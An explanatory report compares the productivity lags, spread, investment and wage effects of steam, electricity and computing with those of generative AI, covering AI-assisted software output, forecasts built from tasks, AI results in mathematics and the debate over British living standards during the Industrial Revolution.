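Steam took about 80 years to raise productivity, electricity about 40 and computing under 30, if computing starts with the microchip in 1959. The lags probably differ mainly because prices fell at different rates. Computer prices fell by about 20% a year between 1974 and 2004, halving roughly every three years. The cost of a steam horsepower fell by about 2% a year between 1830 and 1910, so it took about 35 years to halve.

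This trend rests on only three data points, though, and it depends on the start dates chosen. Watt was improving an engine that Thomas Newcomen had introduced in 1712, and counting from that year, steam took nearly 140 years to raise productivity. Computing took about 40 years if we count from the first electronic computers in the 1940s, much the same as electricity.

### What the estimates leave out

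Only one row of the table includes spillovers, which are benefits to other industries that the owners and makers of the equipment don't get paid for. Leaving them out probably makes little difference for steam before 1850. Railways, for example, did little to change where industry was located, because canals had already let Birmingham and Manchester grow. Later spillovers may have been much larger. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and made it easier to run large factories close together. Adding these gains would make steam's effect look even later. It might not change the comparison with computing, which also has spillovers that nobody has measured convincingly.

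New goods cause a different problem. A computer that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast is really cheaper, and American statisticians adjust its price to reflect this. Historians have no such adjustment for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, the figure for 1974 to 1990 would fall from 0.68 to about 0.5, still above steam's peak of 0.41. The table also captures little of the work saved at home, because an electric motor counts as capital in a factory but not in a family's washing machine.

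The "more equipment" column may overstate what each technology contributed. If nobody had invented the railway, investors would have put at least some of their money into something else, which would also have raised output. The economic historian Robert Fogel therefore argued for counting only the TFP part. This lowers all three technologies' contributions, but steam still adds almost nothing before 1830, and computing still adds the most.

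### Was 1870 to 1940 the bigger break?

Several writers think the most important change came after the Industrial Revolution. Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, argues for 1867 to 1914 in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005). His list of inventions from those years includes practical dynamos, electric light, the petrol engine, the telephone and synthetic ammonia for fertiliser. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), dates the change to 1870. He emphasises institutions more than Smil does, above all the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation, which made invention routine.

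The American economist Robert Gordon describes American total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1891 and 1972 as "one big wave" set off by a few clusters of great inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, and communications and entertainment. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) reports his estimates of TFP growth as 0.46% a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.89% from 1920 to 1970 and 0.64% from 1970 to 2014.

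Bakker and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the American economy into 38 industries. The industries behind the great inventions produced just under 40% of total factor productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. Including spillovers might raise their share to 55% for the 1930s. Much of the rest came from industries such as construction, farming and food.

This is a problem for Gordon's explanation, but it makes the period look more remarkable. Even outside the great-invention industries, American TFP grew by 1.0% a year between 1899 and 1941, about twice the rate for the whole British economy during the Industrial Revolution. Productivity growth reached most of the American economy, whereas a few industries had accounted for most of it in Britain.

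The timing fits less well, because fast productivity growth mostly came after the decades of famous inventions, as it had with steam. Most of the inventions on Smil's list date from before 1900, but on Gordon's own figures productivity growth was slow until 1920. Bakker and colleagues find that it was fastest between 1960 and 1973, at 2.21% a year.

The break was also much clearer in America than in Britain, which suggests that a period can be epochal for the leading economy but rather disappointing for the previous leader. British TFP grew by about 0.4% a year between 1873 and 1913, no faster than in the mid-19th century. Britain did better between the wars but still lagged far behind America in the newest industries, such as cars, electrical machinery and chemicals.

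The period from 1870 to 1940 has the stronger claim on size and breadth, but the Industrial Revolution changed the trend in growth more, because it ended centuries of near-stagnation, whereas American growth was already close to its modern rate by the 1870s. It is also hard to divide the credit between the two periods. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technical progress in the long run. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution deserves some of the credit for electricity and the car. DeLong would give more of that credit to the research laboratories.

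### Counting breakthroughs in patents

Lists of great inventions depend on who draws them up. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, 2020) tried to avoid this by using a computer to compare the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that an important patent should be unlike the patents before it and like many of those that follow. For example, no earlier patent closely resembled Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent, but sixteen in the next five years did.

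The method first gives each word in a patent a weight. A word counts for more if the patent uses it often and earlier patents rarely did. The restriction to earlier patents matters because of cases like Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor. "Alternating current" later became a common phrase, so a method that looked at all patents would treat it as unimportant. The similarity of two patents is then a number from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions), and each patent gets a score:

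importance = total similarity to patents of the next 10 years / total similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

A patent would score 3 if its similarities to earlier patents added up to 20 and its similarities to later ones added up to 60. Kelly and colleagues then subtract each year's average score, because language and the number of patents change over time. They class the top 10% of all patents as breakthroughs and count how many there were per person in each year.

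The index has three peaks: 1870 to 1880, when electricity and transport were important; 1920 to 1935, when chemicals were; and 1985 until the data end, when computing and genetics were. This supports the view that 1870 to 1940 was unusually inventive, but the inventions came in two waves, and the quieter stretch between them includes much of the period Smil picks out.

To check the index, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 historically famous patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents on the index, and above 54% by number of citations from later patents. But the index put pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. It can also miss inventions that took more than ten years to catch on, which is a problem because steam and electricity spread slowly. The third peak may be too high, because companies began to patent software much more readily, and early patents look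 influential when many similar ones follow.

The index's third peak also conflicts with Gordon's view that recent innovation has been much less important than that of his "one big wave". Poets&Quants' *Kellogg's Papanikolaou: Breakthrough Innovations Are Alive and Well* (2019) reports that Papanikolaou and his co-authors consider the current wave comparable to the earlier ones, although they agree with Gordon that productivity growth has slowed. Both views could be right, since a count of breakthroughs doesn't measure how much each one adds to output. The index also can't show whether any of these waves was bigger than the Industrial Revolution, because it covers only American patents and starts in 1840.

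## How do AI's spread, investment and productivity effects compare so far?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, has reached more Americans in its first years than the personal computer or the internet did. Investment in it is large, but still well below that of Britain's railway boom in the 1840s as a share of the economy. Any effect on national productivity has been hard to find so far. AI has changed mathematics far more than the economy, which matters to the comparison if the Industrial Revolution was mainly a change in how people invent things.

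### Which technology spread fastest?

By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three, the earliest point researchers could measure (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Generative AI use reached 45% by late 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 2026) and 62% by May 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 2026).

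Much of this lead comes from price. The IBM PC cost more than $1,500 when it went on sale in 1981, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. AI spread quickly partly because computers and the internet had spread first.

The gap between AI's spread and the personal computer's is much smaller at work. Generative AI reached 28% of American workers in two years, and the personal computer reached 25% in three, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*. In a working paper, an early version of the research, Bick and Blandin judged that AI was spreading through workplaces as fast as the computer had. In the published version, which uses later surveys, they concluded that AI was spreading faster.

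Frequent use is less common than these figures suggest. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday. In Stanford's May 2026 figures, which also cover use at home, nearly 90% of users said they used AI every week and a quarter said they used it every day, or about 55% and 15% of everyone surveyed.

None of these definitions works well for steam, because a family in 1830 could wear machine-spun cotton without ever going near an engine, and one engine could drive a mill with hundreds of workers. A better measure for steam and electricity is how much production used them. The closest equivalent for AI comes from Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which covers a study of 30 million contributions to programs written in Python. It reports that programmers in the United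 States wrote about a third of new software functions with AI by the end of 2024.

| Definition | AI | Earlier technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used, US adults | nearly 40% after 2 years | internet: 20% after 2 years; computer: 20% after 3 |
| Used at work, US workers | 28% after 2 years | computer: 25% after 3 years |
| Used in production, leading sector | about a third of new software functions after 2½ years | electricity: no more than 10% of US factory power after 18 years, 80% after 48; steam: 23% of British steam and water power after 31 years, 50% after 61 |
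| Share of all work hours | 1–5% after about 2 years | no comparable figures |

The third row starts from the launch of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2022, Thomas Edison's New York power station in 1882 and Watt's patent in 1769. AI is far ahead, but the comparison overstates its lead. An electric motor supplied all the power for the machine it drove, whereas AI may have written only a few lines of a function. Software is also a much smaller part of the economy than manufacturing was in 1900. Bick and Blandin's working paper estimates that workers across the whole economy were using AI for only 1% to 5% of their working hours.

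It is also unclear how much further AI will spread at work. One recent American survey shows workplace use falling, while two others show it still rising towards 50%. In surveys of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, the share of firms that expected to start using some form of AI within three years exceeded the share that expected to stop by only 4 percentage points. The effect of AI could still grow even if few more firms adopt it, because a firm counts as an adopter whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or agents do half of its accounting.

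### Data centres and railways

In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses spent the equivalent of 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts the average from 2009 to 2024 at 1.3%. Businesses would have bought many of these computers anyway, so the extra 1.2% of GDP measures the AI boom better than the full 2.5%.

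Britain's railway boom was bigger relative to GDP. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* reports that investment rose from 5% to 13% of British GDP between 1844 and 1847. These figures seem to cover all investment, so the eight-point rise is only a rough guide to railway spending. Economic historians usually put railway building alone at about 7% of GDP in 1847, which is nearly three times the whole American total for 2026 and nearly six times the extra 1.2%.

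AI investment may catch up over a longer period. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that it will average about 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a total of $10.3 trillion. Relative to the economy, this would be larger than America's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms. Annual investment would still be only about half of Britain's railway peak as a share of GDP, but the eight-year total would equal 29% of one year's GDP.

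That projection assumes companies can keep finding the money. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, exceed the cash the five companies generate from their operations. They therefore increasingly depend on outside investors and lenders, as the railway companies did. When the railway bubble burst, British investment fell by half and unemployment doubled.

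About two-thirds of the cost of a data centre campus for training AI is computing equipment, which goes out of date within years, while trains still run on many of the lines that Britain built in the 1840s. A country that spends 3% of GDP on chips every year may therefore have less useful capital after two decades than one that spent the same amount on track. America also imports much of its computing equipment. When a company buys a $30,000 chip from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so the purchase adds nothing directly to American GDP.

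### Productivity up to late 2026

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. This was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and about equal to the average since the late 1940s. It was higher than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so AI may have contributed something, but productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle.

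Workers' own reports suggest that AI's contribution to productivity growth could already be substantial. Workers surveyed for Bick and Blandin's working paper reported time savings equivalent to 1.4% of all work hours in the economy. If they had used all of that time for equally productive work, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4% over two years, or 0.7% a year. That is more than steam contributed in its best two decades, and about half of what computing and telecoms contributed from 1995 to 2004. The real figure is probably lower, because people may overestimate the time they save and may not use all of it for more work.

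Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found a statistically significant link between AI adoption and productivity across industries, of similar size in America and Europe. They do not claim that the link is causal. Fast-growing industries such as software tend to adopt new technology early, so a link could appear even if AI had no effect on productivity.

### Why more code has not meant as much more software

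*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how faster work translates into more output. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A comparison with developers from the same year could have been misleading, because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

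The tools came in three generations. The first completed lines as the developer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the developer, and the third worked on a task alone. This is how much activity rose at each stage for developers who adopted all three:

| Stage | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
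| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and prepare it for release, and AI had not sped up those steps nearly as much as coding.

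Their model treats each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort applied to it. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. An elasticity of zero means that they can't replace each other at all, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is low. For a single stage in which both inputs have equal weight (a simplification), output is then

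Y = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the code that arrives and H is the human effort. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even with an unlimited supply of code, it could never pass 1.26. But if the team also doubles its human effort, output rises to 2.27. Once code is plentiful, another reviewer is worth far more than another coding agent.

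Hand weaving was a similar bottleneck in the cotton industry until the power loom removed it. If AI becomes good enough at reviewing its own code, it could remove the bottleneck in software too, and the gap between commits and releases would shrink.

Releases may not be the last bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, though by very different amounts in different stores. But people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not grown, and the share of new apps that hardly anyone used had risen. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to find users, but the data don't show which.

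The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving a lot of money without leading to a public release. It also counts a release with twenty new features the same as a release with one. The 30% could therefore understate useful output. But generative AI has advanced furthest in software, so there is little reason to expect larger gains in most other kinds of work during the same years.

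### Forecasts built from tasks

Economists often forecast AI's effect on productivity by dividing the economy into tasks and multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

The share of tasks means their share of the economy's costs, so a task that takes a lot of expensive time counts for more than a cheap one.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with chatbots had found labour savings averaging 27%, and labour was a little over half of costs, so the total saving on each task was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in TFP of 0.66% over the decade, or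 less than 0.07% a year.

Later estimates are mostly higher. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast a gain of 1.5% by 2035. The same year, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points a year in November 2025 from a sample of conversations with its model Claude. In January 2026 it lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. The OECD and Anthropic figures are not directly comparable with Acemoglu's, because labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment.

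The estimates differ so much mainly because small changes to the inputs multiply. Suppose that Acemoglu was right about the 20% of tasks, but that 60% of them are worth automating and the average saving is 40% of the cost. The gain over ten years is then 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 4.8%, seven times his estimate. His own figure for the share worth automating, 23%, is probably too low for chatbots. It came from research on computer vision, which often needs cameras and custom systems, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in minutes. Anthropic's estimate is probably too high, because it relied on Claude's own judgement of how much time it saved, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks that it does well.

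Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low. If workers were saving 1.4% of their hours by 2024, total costs had already fallen by about 0.75%, more than he expected in a decade. But that calculation again relies on workers' own estimates of the time they save. The higher forecasts could be wrong too, since the simple formula assumes that savings on different tasks add up. If AI produces code faster than reviewers can check it, as in the GitHub study, the gain for the whole firm will be smaller than the formula implies.

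The formula also uses a fixed list of tasks. It can estimate how much cheaper today's products might become, but it leaves out discoveries that AI might help people make. The same calculation for Britain in 1780 would have included spinning and pumping water out of mines, but not the railway.

### A new method of invention

Crafts thinks the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution itself were less important than a lasting improvement in people's ability to invent. If a machine brings a one-time cost saving that raises output by 4%, output is still only 4% higher a century later. If better ways of inventing raise annual TFP growth from 0.3% to 0.7%, roughly the change in Britain between the late 18th century and the mid-19th, the gain compounds. Output is about 4% higher than it would have been after ten years, and 49% higher after a century.

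Crafts thought AI might have an effect of this kind because it could raise the productivity of research. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern had similarly argued in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018) that AI's effect on how people invent could be larger than its effect on the efficiency of the existing economy. Crafts also expected the benefits to arrive sooner than they had with steam or electricity, citing better science, higher research spending and more sophisticated capital markets (University of Sussex, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, 2021).

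Mathematics is a good place to look for such an effect, because open problems are public and it is usually clear when someone has solved one. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four. The recent annualized rate is sixteen times that record.

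Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So AI does not seem to have produced mostly easier results, such as a single counterexample that a computer can find by searching.

The results were also cheap. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, reported new results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, and estimates the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. But OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per success was about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even $11,000 is far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

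A new method of invention should also lead to further discoveries, and there are early signs of this. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians used techniques related to one recent advance to solve other important problems within days. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has spent decades on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, told the magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

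It is much less clear how far this carries over to the rest of science. A computer can check a proof without a laboratory, a factory or a patient, so mathematics has few of the bottlenecks that slow other research. If AI proposed ten times as many drugs, researchers would still have to test them on people. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, because this is how mathematical progress has usually reached technology.

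### Solutions and understanding

Many mathematicians doubt that solved problems are the right thing to count. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

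Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of new insights, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists say AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing the earlier work they draw on. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems that AI may now solve first.

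If they are right, the count of 32 overstates the change, because it counts a proof that nobody has digested the same as one that opened a new field. It may have the same weakness as a count of commits in software. AI has greatly increased the supply of proofs, but mathematicians can't digest them sixteen times as fast.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen replies that ideas about what counts as understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. He thinks groups of mathematicians will learn to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

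Nguyen's examples show that mathematicians can cope with some proofs that nobody fully understands, but those proofs arrived over decades, while OpenAI released 372 results in a day. For the economy, it may matter more whether people need to understand the proofs at all. Aaronson points out that the alternative is to leave understanding and applying new ideas to AI models as well. That would remove the human bottleneck, but also much of what the medallists value in mathematics.

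## Did early industrialisation leave workers worse off?

On one of the most widely used series, an average British wage bought only about 5% more in 1830 than in 1790. Over roughly the same period, many people worked longer, children started work younger, and life expectancy in the largest towns probably fell. Historians still disagree about how much wages rose and whether factory owners took most of the gains from growth.

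### The 46% and the 12%

According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey made the 1780–1840 figures famous in *The Technology Trap* (2019), which treats the period as a warning about AI.

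Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeats the comparison with the newest output estimates. He finds that output per worker rose by 15.9% between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by 11.6%, which does not look much like a pause in wage growth. The table shows his index numbers, with 1770 as 100. Both wage columns use the same money wages, but one adjusts them for the cost of living and the other for the prices of everything Britain produced.

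| Year | Real wage (cost of living) | Real wage (output prices) | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1790 | 109.3 | 97.6 | 104.2 |
| 1800 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 113.8 |
| 1820 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 115.9 |
| 1830 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 124.7 |
| 1840 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 143.9 |
| 1850 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 154.3 |
| 1860 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 164.1 |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a comparison that ends in 1820 misses the gap between output per worker and real wages that opened soon afterwards. By 1840, output per worker was 44% above its 1770 level, while wages adjusted for the cost of living had risen only 27%. Most of the gap had closed by 1850.

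Crafts also corrected Frey's figures. Allen's method should have given 39% growth in output per worker, not 46%. Frey's 12% figure for wage growth came from Charles Feinstein's original price index, and Allen's own index gives 18%. Output per worker grew 3.8 times as much as wages in Frey's figures, but 1.6 times as much in Crafts's figures for 1770 to 1840.

But the cost-of-living column is Allen's own wage series. Crafts differs from Allen in finding that there was less growth for workers to share in, not that they were better paid.

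### Why the wage estimates differ

Other historians do think that workers were better paid. Crafts gives these estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840:

| Estimate | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Much of the disagreement is about the price index, a weighted average of the prices that workers paid, because small choices in it have large effects. If food and rent become 20% more expensive while clothing becomes 40% cheaper, the cost of living rises by 5% for a family that spends a quarter of its money on clothing, but by 14% for a family that spends a tenth. A 20% pay rise is then a real gain of 14% for the first family and 5% for the second.

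Allen attributes Gregory Clark's optimism about wages to a new price index of this kind. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he considered the best prices and weights from Clark's index and Feinstein's, and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. Allen is not a neutral judge here. But Crafts, who disagrees with him about much else, also sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data, and Allen points out that even Clark's index shows a pause in wage growth.

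The other estimate differs because of the number of days people worked. Most surviving records give a day's pay, so historians have usually multiplied it by 250 to get a yearly income. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) avoids this assumption by using 6,800 payments to unskilled men on yearly contracts between 1260 and 1850. Many of these men also got board and lodging, which the paper values at the price of a fixed basket of food, drink, clothing, fuel and rent.

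They could then work out how many days a day labourer needed to work to earn as much as a farm servant did in a year. If a servant received £5 in cash and board and lodging worth £10, a labourer on a shilling a day (a twentieth of a pound) had to work 300 days to match him. By this method, the estimated working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

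The method assumes that men moved freely between yearly and daily work, so that neither paid much better over a year. Humphries and Weisdorf tested a version in which day labourers earned between 5% and 25% more, depending on the century, and the trend hardly changed. A more serious worry is that yearly contracts were becoming unusual, and by 1871 only about 16% of hired farm workers had them. Bouscasse and colleagues also note that an earlier study using the same method but poorer data found only modest changes in the working year.

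Even if the 35% is right, it is a rise in yearly income, not in the daily wage. A labourer who goes from working 250 days a year to 330 earns 32% more at the same daily wage. Humphries and Weisdorf themselves think workers probably had to work more days a year for their gains. They also find that a man's income alone could not keep an average family of two adults and three children in "respectable" conditions until the 19th century.

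### Who got the growth?

A slow rise in wages does not show that owners took the gains. For that, one has to look at the labour share:

labour share = (money wage × workers) / (price of output × output)

Dividing the top and the bottom by the number of workers and by the price of output turns this into the real wage divided by output per worker. So if the share in some starting year is known, the share in any later year is

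later share = starting share × (growth of real wage / growth of output per worker)

where growth means the later value divided by the earlier one. The real wage here has to be the wage divided by the price of output, because the formula compares wages with the value of what the country produces. Allen didn't have a good price series for output, so he used wages corrected for the cost of living.

The choice of price index strongly affects the estimated change in labour's share. Allen and Crafts both put that share at 55.8% in 1800. Between 1800 and 1840, output per worker grew by a factor of 143.9 / 113.8 = 1.26. Wages corrected for the cost of living grew by a factor of 127.1 / 109.3 = 1.16, so labour's share would have fallen to 51.3% by 1840. The same money wages corrected for output prices grew by a factor of 139.8 / 104.2 = 1.34, so the share would have risen to 59.2%.

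By 1860 the two historians' estimates are much further apart, at 44.4% for Allen and 60.2% for Crafts. (Crafts's index numbers imply about 62%.) The deflator explains only part of this gap. Using wages deflated by the cost of living in Crafts's calculation for 1860 lowers the share to about 55%, still ten points above Allen's. Most of the rest comes from output per worker, which grew by about 69% between 1800 and 1860 in Allen's figures and by 44% in the newer ones.

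Allen anticipated the complaint about deflators by also calculating labour's share of national income in the prices of the time, which needs no price index. He found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But this calculation relies on Deane and Cole's estimates of national income in those prices, which Clark thinks are too low for 1801. If Clark is right, labour's share was lower in 1801 and fell by less.

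The best evidence against a large fall in labour's share of income comes from Allen's own later work. In 2019 he estimated the share from social tables, in which contemporary writers listed how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. He got 56.6% for both 1798 and 1846. Crafts does find an earlier fall, from 61.0% in 1770 to 55.8% in 1800, so any fall may have happened in the late 18th century, before steam mattered much.

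On Crafts's figures, factory owners gained their bigger share of national income from landowners. Between 1770 and 1860, capital's share rose from 17.2% to 31.3%, while the share of land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. Crafts calls this a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche".

A steady labour share did little for a family that spent most of its money on food. The goods getting cheaper fastest were exports such as cotton cloth, and many of the people who benefited from the lower prices lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44%, so Britain had to export about 80% more to buy the same imports. Wages rose relative to the price of cloth, which made labour more expensive for mill owners, but a weaver's living standard depended more on how wages compared with the price of bread.

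### Why wages grew so slowly

Slow productivity growth limited how fast wages could grow. Crafts puts total factor productivity growth at 0.38% a year from 1800 to 1830, when labour received about 60% of national income. If rents and profit rates had not risen, wages could have grown by 0.38 / 0.6, or roughly 0.6% a year. They did grow by about that much when adjusted for output prices, but by 0.15% a year when adjusted for the cost of living.

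Allen thinks the new technology itself held wages down, because it needed so much capital. In his model, an invention that makes each worker more productive has the same effect as a sudden increase in the number of workers, which makes capital scarce. Labour was a very poor substitute for capital, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810. For example, a family that moved to a factory town needed a house and a street however cheap its labour was. Because capital was scarce, it earned high profits. In Allen's figures, the profit rate roughly doubled, from 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% in the mid-19th.

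The same profits eventually ended the pause by funding investment. Workers' household budgets show that they saved nothing on average, while Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landlords about 14%. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital for the new methods, and wages began to rise in line with output.

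This model reproduces both the pause and its end quite accurately, but Allen calibrated it with a labour share of 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, so the ten-point fall was an input. The timing of the fall between those dates came out of the model, which is a success. But if Crafts is right and the share barely changed, much of what the model explains did not happen.

Allen's simulations also support a different culprit. When he removed the growth of population and kept everything else, the pause disappeared.

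British population growth rose from 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next half-century. Earlier studies suggest that the pre-industrial economy could support growth of a little under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Crafts calculates that by 1820 the population was 35% larger than it would have been at that rate. In earlier centuries each extra 1% of people had lowered wages by about 0.7%, so real wages should have fallen by about a quarter. Instead, they rose by 11.6%. Crafts therefore regards the small increase as "really quite a good outcome".

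Bouscasse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from six centuries of data on wages and population, and offer it as an alternative to the idea that the gains went to owners of capital. But they use Clark's wage series, in which wages stagnate in the 18th century and rise sharply after 1800, so the pause in wage growth they explain comes mostly before the one Allen describes.

Population growth can't be the whole explanation, since population grew about as fast after 1860 and wages rose anyway. Allen argues that this was because capital had caught up. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates suggest another reason, which is that land was becoming less important. In their model, once investment had adjusted, a 10% larger population lowered wages by about 7% before industrialisation but only about 4.5% by 1860.

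The remaining possible causes are war and food prices. Several historians have blamed bad harvests and the wars with France for high food prices at the start of the 19th century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, for keeping them high until 1846. Allen suspects that these factors were incidental because his model fits without them. That is a weak argument, because a model can fit well even when it attributes the effects of one cause to another. Humphries and Weisdorf find that the largest setback to yearly incomes came during the French wars of 1792 to 1802.

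The timing of wage growth only partly fits explanations based on war and the Corn Laws. Peace came in 1815, but the real wage in Crafts's table was only 2% higher in 1830 than in 1820. It then rose by 17% between 1840 and 1850, the decade in which Parliament repealed the Corn Laws. Cheaper food may have helped, although investment in railways was also booming. Population growth seems the best-supported cause, because it holds down wages in models that otherwise give different results, though war probably made the worst years harder.

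### What wages leave out

The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that some of the bitterest conflicts of the period "turned on issues which are not encompassed by cost-of-living series". He meant issues such as health, working hours, child labour and independence. We have figures for some of these, though most are less reliable than the wage data.

Yearly working hours rose by about a fifth or more between 1760 and 1830, according to the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth. He studied court records in which witnesses described what they had been doing at the time of a crime. If few witnesses were at work on Monday mornings, Monday was probably a day off for many people. Voth found that the custom of taking Mondays off, known as Saint Monday, largely died out in London, along with many old religious holidays. Humphries and Weisdorf cite his estimate of a working year as long as 330 days. A year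 has only 313 days that aren't Sundays, so either the estimate is too high or some people worked on Sundays too.

Output per worker rose by 25% between 1770 and 1830. If hours rose by a fifth over the same period, output per hour rose by only about 4%, and the real wage per hour fell by about 5%. The evidence for longer hours comes from a small number of witnesses, mostly in London and the north, so that fall is not established. But even a much smaller rise in hours would offset most of the gain in wages.

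Life expectancy at birth in England rose from about 35 years in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, according to estimates from parish registers by the historian E. A. Wrigley and his colleagues. It then hardly rose for a generation. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that in provincial towns of more than 100,000 people it fell from about 35 in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. These figures are low mostly because so many babies and small children died, and someone who reached 29 could expect to live for decades more.

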